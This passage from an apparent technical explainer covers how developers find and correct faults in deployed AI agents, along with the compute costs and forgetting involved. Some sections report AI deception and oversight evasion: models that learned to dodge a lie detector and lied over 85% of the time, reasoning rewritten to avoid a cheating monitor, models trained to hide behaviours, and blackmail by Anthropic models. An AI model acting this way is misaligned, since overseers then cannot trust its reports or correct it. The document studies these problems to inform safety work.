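Testers can find rare responses by putting the same request to a model many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Sampling this much takes a lot of compute, so they also altered the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more likely. They then weighted the answers to correct for the alteration, so that an answer 100 times as likely in the altered model counted as one hundredth of an answer. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate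 rates of around one in 10,000.

The altered model also produces bad answers that a developer could use as training examples. But Angell and colleagues needed access to the model's internal signals and some safe and unsafe examples to work out how to alter it. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the rate of bad answers by several orders of magnitude, so a developer may learn little about one supplier page by testing another.

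If rare pages cause the fault, testers have to find or invent those pages, and AI agents can do some of this work. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri, a tool in which one model looks for misconduct in another by inventing scenarios, simulating the tools the other model would use, and talking with it over many turns. *AuditBench* (2026) tests investigating agents on 56 models, each trained to hide one of 14 behaviours. Some tools produced accurate suggestions about the hidden behaviour, but the agents did not always use them well.

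The search also depends on what the investigator already suspects. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), each automated auditor starts with a description of the model's job and the behaviour to look for, and results can change with the context it receives. An auditor looking for bribes might never test a scenario involving a paid endorsement. Jones and colleagues point out that a determined search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, yet miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

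### Synthetic examples and written principles

Once a developer knows the cause of a fault, it can have a language model write the training examples. To correct the purchasing agents, it could generate 10,000 pairs of supplier pages that differ only in a paid endorsement, with the same correct order for both. The developer doesn't have to wait for real cases, and it avoids much of the labelling because the correct order is known in advance. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used several leading models to create about 65,000 examples that each pair a truthful answer with a deceptive one.

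Synthetic examples may be too easy. An agent that learns to ignore a "sponsored" badge may still trust a paid recommendation written as a customer's story. The model that writes the examples can also pass on its habits. Model output reused as training data, for example, helped spread ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins.

Written principles can cover situations for which nobody has collected examples. A developer might write that suppliers' payments must not influence orders, explain why, and train the model on text that applies the principle. Training on such principles helped Anthropic stop its models from resorting to blackmail, although it is hard to predict how far a correction will spread from a few cases. A principle also has to be clear about disputed cases. "Choose suppliers on merit" leaves unclear whether a certificate that suppliers pay for counts as merit. Even a clear principle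 will not help an agent that cannot tell which recommendations someone paid for.

### AI graders as a source of labels

AI graders are cheap enough to label every order, and unlike user ratings, they don't depend on customers noticing a problem. But training results depend heavily on the grader's quality. Plesner and colleagues trained a model with AI graders in place of automatic program tests. The model scored 0.487 before this training, 0.704 after training with a 4-billion-parameter grader, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader, and 0.900 with the real tests. Each grader result comes from a single run, so the exact gap between the two graders is uncertain.

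A grader built from the same model as the purchasing agents may be swayed by the same endorsements. It would then misgrade the orders that the correction is supposed to change. Combining several graders helps less with shared errors like these than with random ones. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), a system that combined several AI judges withstood random errors in its training data better than consistent bias.

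Debate does not reliably make up for a weak grader either. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Most of the AI judges did not improve nearly as much as the human judges did. An AI critic can also help a grader by looking for flaws, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critics sometimes invent them.

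### Training on the detector's verdicts

A developer with a working detector may want to use it in training and penalise whatever it flags. The model can then improve its score by no longer committing the fault, or by committing it in ways the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave tested whether a model learns to tell the truth or to evade detection when a lie detector influences its training labels. They built the detector from a model's internal signals, using 5% of their examples. They assumed that labellers prefer a pleasing lie unless warned, so in labelling the rest they gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. A lie that the detector catches half the time then earns 0.5 points on average, less than a truthful answer. But a model that learns which lies the detector misses can earn 2 points every time.

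Reinforcement learning gives a model the chance to discover lies that the detector misses. Some models in these experiments learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. Others became honest, either because the detector caught enough lies or because training strongly penalised departures from the starting model. When models learned only from a fixed set of answers, lying stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, and more capable models may be better at finding lies that escape detection.

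If the distributor's detector looks for mentions of endorsements in the reasons agents give for their orders, training against it could produce agents that choose the same suppliers but cite delivery times instead. Cundy and Gleave describe a similar result from earlier work, in which developers penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat and its written reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor.

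The number of flags would fall whether the agents had stopped following endorsements or had only stopped mentioning them. To tell which happened, the distributor needs a check that wasn't used in training, such as new pairs of pages with and without an endorsement.

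## What post-training costs in compute

Once a developer has examples or a reward to train on, the compute it needs depends on how much of the model's training it repeats. A small corrective patch adds some fine-tuning to the finished model. A full rerun of post-training goes back to the base model, the model as it stood after pretraining, and repeats everything since. Training a new base model means repeating pretraining as well, and can take tens of thousands of times as much compute as a patch.

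### Patches, reruns and new base models

Suppose the distributor's agents run on a model with 100 billion active parameters, the weights used to compute each token. The developer wants to stop the agents from following paid endorsements, and has generated 20,000 supplier pages of 5,000 tokens each, with the correct order for every page. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass through these 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 42 hours, which would cost 125 dollars at 3 dollars an hour.

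Reinforcement learning takes more compute, though the published figures for small models are still modest. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 chip-hours for each run on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Glasseek* (2026) reports 240 chip-hours for training a 9-billion-parameter search agent on demonstrations and 1,536 for the reinforcement learning that followed. The research agent in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) cost about 1,700 dollars to train, compared with more than 30,000 for an earlier recipe. *DEEPRUBRIC* scored each attempt against a more detailed checklist, and its model needed 140 training steps instead of 1,900. All these runs taught models new skills, and a narrow correction might need less compute.

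When a fault comes from an earlier reward or dataset, as ChatGPT's goblins did, a developer may prefer a full rerun that leaves out the cause. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model with 32 billion parameters, post-training took about nine days. The developers ran each stage several times to find good settings, because little theory exists to predict them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a longer process. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in six areas, such as mathematics and programming, and used them to generate training data for a single model. That model then went through thousands of further steps of reinforcement learning. A developer correcting a fault from the last stage could presumably reuse the specialists' data.

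Pretraining the DeepSeek-V3 base model took 2.664 million chip-hours, or just under two months on 2,048 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Developers do not often need a new base model. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base model, and for 18 months improved its models through post-training alone.

The table shows costs for some of these runs at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek uses. The comparison is rough because the chips differ. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

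| Training | Chip-hours | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, *DEEPRUBRIC* | 3 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning, *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* | 240–288 | 480–576 |
| Reinforcement learning, *DEEPRUBRIC* | 750 | 1,500 |
| Reinforcement learning, *Glasseek* | 1,536 | 3,100 |
| All post-training, DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 | 200,000 |
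| Pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 | 2,664,000 | 5.3 million |

### Why reinforcement learning is expensive

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write each attempt one token at a time before it can be scored. For each token, the chips have to fetch the weights from memory, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the text already exists, so the chips can process all its tokens together. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. Their appendix uses a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1–10%.

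Attempts also differ in length, so chips that finish early may wait for the longest attempts to end. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a faster way of generating tokens that shortens this wait. It also describes running slow checks, such as executing a program the model has written, while other chips keep generating. Khatri and colleagues tested a system in which the generating chips switch to the newest weights partway through an attempt and keep going. It reached about the same final performance as the usual method with considerably less compute.

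A reward carries little information, and Thinking Machines estimates that a model learns roughly 1,000 times less per token from reinforcement learning than from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning usually has the model try the same task several times and compares the scores. Often every attempt scores the same, and the model learns nothing from that task.

This is a serious problem for rare faults. Suppose the distributor's agents make 16 attempts at each of 62,500 ordinary purchases, a million attempts in all, and each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of ending in a forbidden order. Only about 100 of the 62,500 groups will contain both a forbidden order and a good one. The other 99.8% of the compute does nothing to correct the fault. The developer can save a great deal of compute by finding pages on which the agents go wrong half the time, because almost every group is then useful.

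### Estimating the cost of a run

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes another six. For a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs

10¹¹ parameters × 10⁶ attempts × 10⁴ tokens × 8 = 8 × 10²¹ operations.

If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, this takes about 5,600 chip-hours and costs 17,000 dollars. A thousand chips would finish in under six hours. The purchasing example assumes that a full correction costs 2 million dollars, which would pay for about 120 such runs. That figure is therefore more plausible for a full rerun, or for a correction that needs a lot of human work, than for a patch.

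Real runs cost more than this estimate, which assumes that chips run at about 40% of the peak speed of an H800, the chip that DeepSeek used. At Denain and Wu's range of 5–20% of peak, the same run would cost $34,000 to $135,000. Most of the extra time goes into generation. If the chips train at the assumed speed but generate at an eighth of it, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations but nearly three quarters of the chip-hours.

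Agents that use tools can be slower still to train. The search agent in *Glasseek* made 12,800 attempts during reinforcement learning, each taking about seven minutes of chip time. The estimate above allows 20 seconds per attempt for a model more than ten times the size. Search agents read long documents, and the chips may sit idle while a search runs. Training a purchasing agent that opens suppliers' pages would probably involve similar delays. Estimates of this kind work better for pretraining, where the chips' workload is steadier. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses one to predict 2.5 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for all of the model's training.

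Developers also pay for failed runs and for experiments before the final run. Denain and Wu, who work with the research group Epoch AI, found that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If a correction had the same proportions, its compute would cost four to ten times as much as the final run alone. The multiple may be lower for a correction, because these totals include research unrelated to any particular model and a developer that already has a working method should need fewer experiments.

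A run a thousand times larger, with a billion attempts, would take 5.6 million chip-hours at the assumed speed, about twice as many as all of DeepSeek-V3's training used. It would cost $17 million, or $34 million to $135 million at the lower speeds.

### How post-training's share has grown

DeepSeek's post-training grew quickly relative to its pretraining. DeepSeek-V3's post-training in December 2024 used about 0.2% as much compute as its pretraining. That figure probably leaves out the training of the R1 models, from which V3 got some of its reasoning ability. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, published a month later, took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. By December 2025, the post-training budget for V3.2 exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining. A tenth of V3's pretraining cost would be about $530,000, more than 50 times what DeepSeek spent on V3's post-training.

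American developers also increased their post-training compute quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in o3 as in o1. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said the same of Grok 4 compared with Grok 3. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* adds that xAI ran this training at the scale of pretraining, on a cluster of 200,000 chips. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its 2026 model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model.

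Most of this spending went toward improving reasoning, programming and tool use. The total indicates what a developer might pay to repeat all of post-training, but correcting how agents treat endorsements would rarely require repeating the training for skills such as mathematics.

### How much improvement more compute buys

Before it pays for a long run, a developer would like to know how good the result will be. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on this question, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems. They found that the share of problems solved, R, rises with compute, C, along an S-shaped curve:

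R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the starting score, and A is the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose the purchasing agents choose the right supplier on 50% of a set of difficult test pages, the ceiling is 90%, M is 1,000 chip-hours and B is 2. After 1,000 chip-hours the agents would be right 70% of the time, after 2,000 hours 82%, after 4,000 hours 88% and after 8,000 hours 89%. The last 4,000 hours would add less than two percentage points. If the distributor needs 95%, no amount of compute will be enough with this method.

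Some changes to the method raise the ceiling. In one comparison, doing the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other changes, such as the order of the problems, mainly affect how soon the model reaches it. Short trials can mislead developers, because small batches of problems looked better early on but larger batches overtook them. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one while using a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning.

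Fitting the curve partway through a run helps avoid such mistakes. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. A developer could use this to abandon a correction whose ceiling is too low before running the second half. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found forecasts very reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but more variable in coding and planning, where training is noisier. Purchasing probably resembles planning more than mathematics. The paper also reports that most runs end long before the plateau appears, and that until then, assuming a fixed gain for each doubling of compute fits the results just as well. However, the curve describes performance on tasks like the ones in training, and corrections often have to work on unfamiliar pages.

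### What cheap fine-tuning saves

LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, reduces the computation in each training step. For each large matrix, full fine-tuning does one round of multiplications to run the model, a second to trace the error back through it and a third to work out how to change the matrix. LoRA replaces the third with a much smaller calculation for the add-on, so it needs slightly more than two thirds as many operations. The saving is smaller in reinforcement learning because the model still has to generate its attempts. LoRA removes about two of the eight operations per parameter per token. If generation takes three quarters of the chip-hours, LoRA saves less than a tenth of the total.

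The saving in memory can matter more. Full fine-tuning stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, and usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model. Thinking Machines found that with LoRA, a developer can train on a set-up only slightly larger than the one it uses to run the model. One server can also hold many add-ons and use them at the same time, so the distributor could try a correction on some of its agents without setting up a second full copy of the model.

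LoRA may be enough even for large runs. Thinking Machines predicts it could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results, because even that model's 5.3 million attempts carried less information than the small add-on that LoRA trains can hold. LoRA works best when the add-on covers all the model's layers, and very large batches of examples per training step hurt its performance more than they hurt full fine-tuning's. Developers also need to adjust the weights in steps about ten times larger than in full fine-tuning, so settings copied from an earlier full run may give poor results.

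### Whether rising costs make corrections rarer

Even if each generation of models needs ten times as much post-training as the last, developers probably won't patch their models less often. The cost of a patch depends on the size of the model and the number of examples, and a developer does not have to repeat the expensive training that came before. Better methods can also offset rising costs. *DEEPRUBRIC* cut the cost of training one kind of agent by a factor of about 17, and xAI reported a sixfold gain in training efficiency for Grok 4. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI found that the price of using AI at a given level of performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history. This would also make training cheaper, because generation is the largest part of the cost of reinforcement learning.

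Developers also release models often enough that many corrections can share a training run with other improvements. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in spring 2026, then Opus 4.8, 5.0 and 5.5 by late September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November, despite cancelling the version in between. A correction ready in time for such a release needs little extra compute.

AI can also reduce the number of experiments needed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight research tasks, including fine-tuning and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent did all the programming. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one chip. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best expert to reach the same score, although with so few tasks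 the true advantage could be anywhere from slight to more than fourfold. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Because the experiments ran one after another, using less compute also meant finishing sooner, which would shorten the correction lag. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as one by an expert.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. A developer correcting a subtle purchasing fault may have neither. The models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, also improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no recent acceleration. AI still helps people with this kind of work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people who used Claude Fable 5 to speed up a fine-tuning program took about 4.4 hours to match what others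 achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. But Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it can't yet, based on early evidence from a different test.

The compute needed for evaluation is harder to reduce because it does not shrink with the correction. If each of the 30,000 test orders needed to check for the rare fault takes 10,000 tokens, the test takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, as many as the 125-dollar patch itself. The developer also has to check the rest of the model's behaviour. During the post-training of *Olmo 3*, evaluating intermediate versions took up a larger share of the compute than it had in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write such long answers. Outside testing also adds time. The evaluation group METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before the model's release. If every small patch needed such a review, a developer would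 have good reason to save up several corrections and test them together.

Large reruns also take chips away from other work. The thousandfold run would occupy a cluster of 200,000 chips for about 28 hours, during which the developer could not use them to train its next model or serve customers. The amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But a developer that uses ten times as much compute for each new model as for the last can still run short, and the loss from delaying that model may far exceed the rental price of the chips. The developer might patch a costly fault at once, but it would probably wait until the next planned release to fix one that needs a full rerun.

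## Why new training erases old abilities

A patch that needs only 125 dollars of compute can still be expensive if it makes the purchasing agents worse at forecasting demand. Neural networks often lose earlier abilities when they learn something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in networks that learned one task after another. Networks can also have the opposite problem and become unable to learn. A network needs stability to retain old abilities and plasticity to learn new ones, but measures that help with one often hurt the other. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity dilemma.

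### Shared weights

Many of the weights a model uses to forecast demand also help it choose suppliers and read contracts. When a developer trains it on supplier choice alone, each step changes the weights to reduce the error, or loss, on those examples. The loss does not include forecasting errors, so the same changes can make the model's forecasts worse.

Let g_new list, for every weight, how fast the loss on the new examples rises as that weight increases, and let g_old do the same for the old task. Training moves the weights by −η × g_new, where η is a small step size. The old loss then changes by approximately

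−η (g_old · g_new).

The product in brackets multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, mostly the same changes help both tasks, so the step improves both. If it is negative, the step that improves supplier choice makes forecasting worse.

When a model has already learned forecasting well, the gradient of its forecasting loss (g_old) is close to zero, so the first steps of new training do little harm. The damage then grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move. It also depends on the curvature of the forecasting loss, which is how sharply that loss rises when a weight moves away from its best value.

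Forgetting comes from learning tasks one after another. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that if a developer mixes examples of all the tasks together, training can find weights that suit all of them. A correction to a finished model is learned after its other tasks, so it risks causing this forgetting.

### Elastic weight consolidation

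Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, proposed a way to protect the weights that old tasks depend on. Large networks have many settings of the weights that perform equally well, so a good solution to the new task probably exists close to the old one. To find it, they start from Bayes' rule. If θ stands for the weights, A for the old data and B for the new data, then

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B).

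The first term on the right measures how well the weights explain the new data, and is simply the new loss with its sign reversed. The last term does not depend on the weights. Everything the network learned from the old data is therefore in the middle term. Nobody can calculate that term exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the weight's old value θ*. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so finding the most probable weights means minimising

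L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

Here L_B is the new loss, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which near the old optimum equals the curvature of the old loss. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, and pulls hardest on the weights that matter most to the old task. This method is called elastic weight consolidation (EWC).

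Suppose a model has a single weight, θ. The old task's loss is lowest at θ = 0, and the correction's is lowest at θ = 1. If the correction's loss has curvature 1 and the penalty strength λ is also 1, training minimises ½(θ − 1)² + ½Fθ², which is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + F).

| Curvature of old task, F | Weight moves to | Rise in old loss | Rise in old loss after a full move to 1 | Share of the correction achieved |
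|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 2 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 99% |

Retraining can correct a behaviour with little damage to old abilities if those abilities don't depend on the same weights. If they do, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects them mostly by preventing much of the correction. Stopping the purchasing agents from favouring the first column of a page might involve few weights that matter for anything else. Teaching them to ignore paid endorsements is probably harder, because they use many of the same weights to learn from genuine customer reviews.

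Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Ordinary training made the network forget earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task. EWC let the network learn new tasks while remembering earlier ones. They then trained networks on ten Atari games in turn and scored them out of ten, with one point for each game played at human level. Without EWC, the total stayed below one because the network never learned to play more than one game. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper of the same title and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows learning.

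### Replay, LoRA and weight averaging

The simplest protection is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training data. Using one old example for every new one would raise the cost of the 125-dollar patch to 250 dollars, which is still very little. Deciding what to replay is harder, because nobody has a complete list of what a large model can do. Whoever trains the model may also no longer have the original data, and the amount of stored data grows with the number of tasks.

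Developers can sometimes predict which abilities a model will lose. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of the forgetting to the model's last layer, which has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary. The rows for tokens that never appear in the new data drift away from their old values. Developers can therefore rank datasets by how much forgetting they will cause in a given model just by counting the tokens in each. For example, if the distributor's correction used only English supplier pages, the agents' Korean might get worse.

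Han and colleagues reduced forgetting by changing one setting of Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient plus a small constant, so even weights with very small gradients can change a lot. Raising that constant for the last layer only removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight experimental setups, with models of up to 12 billion parameters; the eighth was unstable. Combined with replay, the method removed about 80% of the forgetting in a test with Korean text. Repairing the drifted rows after training recovered less than 5%, so the developer has to act before or during the run.

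LoRA limits forgetting by restricting how much training can change, but even a small add-on can greatly alter a model's behaviour. When Han and colleagues trained the last layer alongside the LoRA add-on, forgetting rose 23-fold without their remedy. The add-on is removable, so the distributor could use the corrected version for placing orders and the original for forecasting, if the two jobs are easy to separate.

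Weight averaging takes a point between the old model and the new one. In the single-weight example with a curvature of 4, moving halfway raises the old loss by 0.5 instead of 2 and still achieves 75% of the correction. This result relies on both losses being smooth and bowl-shaped, but the losses of real models are much less regular. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) found that merging models in this way did not reliably reduce forgetting, although it cites earlier work in which merging helped after training on human preferences.

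### Learning from the model's own attempts

On-policy training uses answers the model produces while it is learning. Reinforcement learning normally works this way, but supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations that may be very different from anything the model would have written.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Retaining by Doing*, using models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and measured its average loss on several others, including tests of mathematics and safety. The demonstrations for fine-tuning came from a larger Llama model. The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss means the model improved.

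| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
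| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Fine-tuning made both models better at following instructions, but in every case they lost far more of what they already knew than they gained. Smaller update steps reduced the forgetting, but the models then learned the new task less well, even with more passes through the data.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference by picturing a model's answers as two hills of probability, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Fine-tuning has to put probability wherever the demonstrations lie, and takes some of it from the old hill. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already gives, so it moves the new hill towards better answers and leaves the old one nearly intact. In a simulation where a single hill covered both old knowledge and the new task, reinforcement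 learning caused slightly more forgetting than fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues think real language models are more like the two-hill case.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models' answers on the new task. For an old model P and a new model Q, it is

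KL(P‖Q) = the average of log P(answer) − log Q(answer), over answers drawn from P.

If an agent used to choose equally often between two suppliers, training that changes the split to 60–40 produces a divergence of 0.02, and a change to 90–10 produces 0.51. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models. In a small image network, where they could run many more experiments, it explained 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. Even weighting the movements by Fisher information, as EWC does, gave 58%.

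The image network had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and it could name any even digit for "even" or any odd digit for "odd". If it saw a 4 and answered "4", reinforcement learning left that answer unchanged, whereas a demonstration might train it to answer "8". Both methods would teach it to classify even digits correctly, but the demonstration requires a much bigger change. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing answers, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The content of the training data therefore mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

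A developer correcting purchasing agents can measure the KL divergence using only the new task's data. They could therefore track it during training without a list of every old ability, and stop a run if the divergence grows unusually large. But Chen and colleagues found that the link between this divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

### Cheaper and gentler fine-tuning

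Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and it wastes a lot of compute when the fault is rare. Developers can get some of its protection against forgetting with less compute. Chen and colleagues had a model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on those. The model was at least about as accurate on the new task as with ordinary fine-tuning, with little or no forgetting. Answers generated only once, before training began, protected the model much less.

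Self-distillation also works when a developer has demonstrations but no reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher gets the question and a demonstration, while the student gets only the question and writes its own answer. Training then makes the student's choice of each token more like the teacher's. On a tool-use test, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and all of them with one. With a demonstration, the teacher's KL divergence from the original model was also about half that of a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations.

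With self-distillation, the same model then learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, and kept each skill as it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill faded as soon as training moved on. Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation and took four times as long. At that rate, the distributor's patch would take about a week on one chip instead of 42 hours and cost 500 dollars instead of 125, a small price for keeping the agents' other skills.

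The method depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. Student models also picked up odd habits, such as starting answers with "Based on the text" when there was no text. The method struggled to make large changes, such as teaching step-by-step reasoning to a model that had not done it before. This could matter for corrections, which sometimes have to change how an agent works rather than add a skill.

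Training on demonstrations that contain only final answers can also make a reasoning model's responses shorter and less accurate. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical answers without the reasoning, its responses became almost a third shorter and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7%. A developer who trained purchasing agents on a list of correct orders might similarly teach them to reason less before ordering.

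### How much deployed models forget

Average scores can hide forgetting. If agents forget the delivery terms of 500 suppliers and learn those of 500 others, their score stays the same, but the distributor still has late deliveries. Harmon and colleagues therefore counted individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. They also subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. With k possible answers to each question, that number is

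[(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after).

Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions both before and after training, but 12% of its answers change from right to wrong. Under the formula, guessing accounts for 1.3 percentage points of that, so the model forgot the answers to about 10.7% of the questions even though its score did not change.

Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 30 cases of post-training and further pretraining, chosen to reflect common practice. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, considerably less than experiments on sequential learning had suggested. The larger losses tended to involve culture and factual knowledge, while mathematics and logic often improved. When training taught step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning caused similar amounts of forgetting, whereas the two differed in the experiments by Chen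 and colleagues. Commercial developers may already choose data and settings that limit the damage from fine-tuning.

Larger models forgot less in this study. However, the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which forgetting worsened as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters, so size alone does not reliably predict how much a model will forget.

Harmon and colleagues point out that a model that gives a wrong answer after training may still have the knowledge but fail to retrieve it. Chen and colleagues cite work in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining revived lost abilities. An agent that has become worse at forecasting may therefore be able to recover the skill, but an unwanted habit that the correction only suppressed may return just as easily.

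### Losing the ability to learn

A network that has learned many tasks may no longer be able to learn another. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image networks on thousands of small, about equally hard tasks, such as telling cats from houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. In related experiments, most of the networks' units had become inactive. Penalising large weights helped, and resetting a few little-used units at each step kept networks able to learn for as long as the experiments ran.

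Language models show a milder form of plasticity loss, a decline in the ability to learn new material. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained small models on eight languages in a repeating cycle, with 5 billion tokens of each language per cycle. After every cycle, they tested how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned more slowly, but the decline began later in larger ones. In a model with 83 million parameters, it began after seven cycles, or 280 billion tokens. Plasticity also declined when the languages were mixed throughout training, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause.

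These amounts of training are far larger than any patch requires. The distributor's correction used 100 million tokens, so it would take 2,800 such corrections to reach 280 billion. Commercial models are also more than a thousand times larger than the one that declined at 280 billion tokens. Fine-tuning may reduce plasticity faster than this kind of training does, but a few dozen patches seem unlikely to leave a large model unable to learn.

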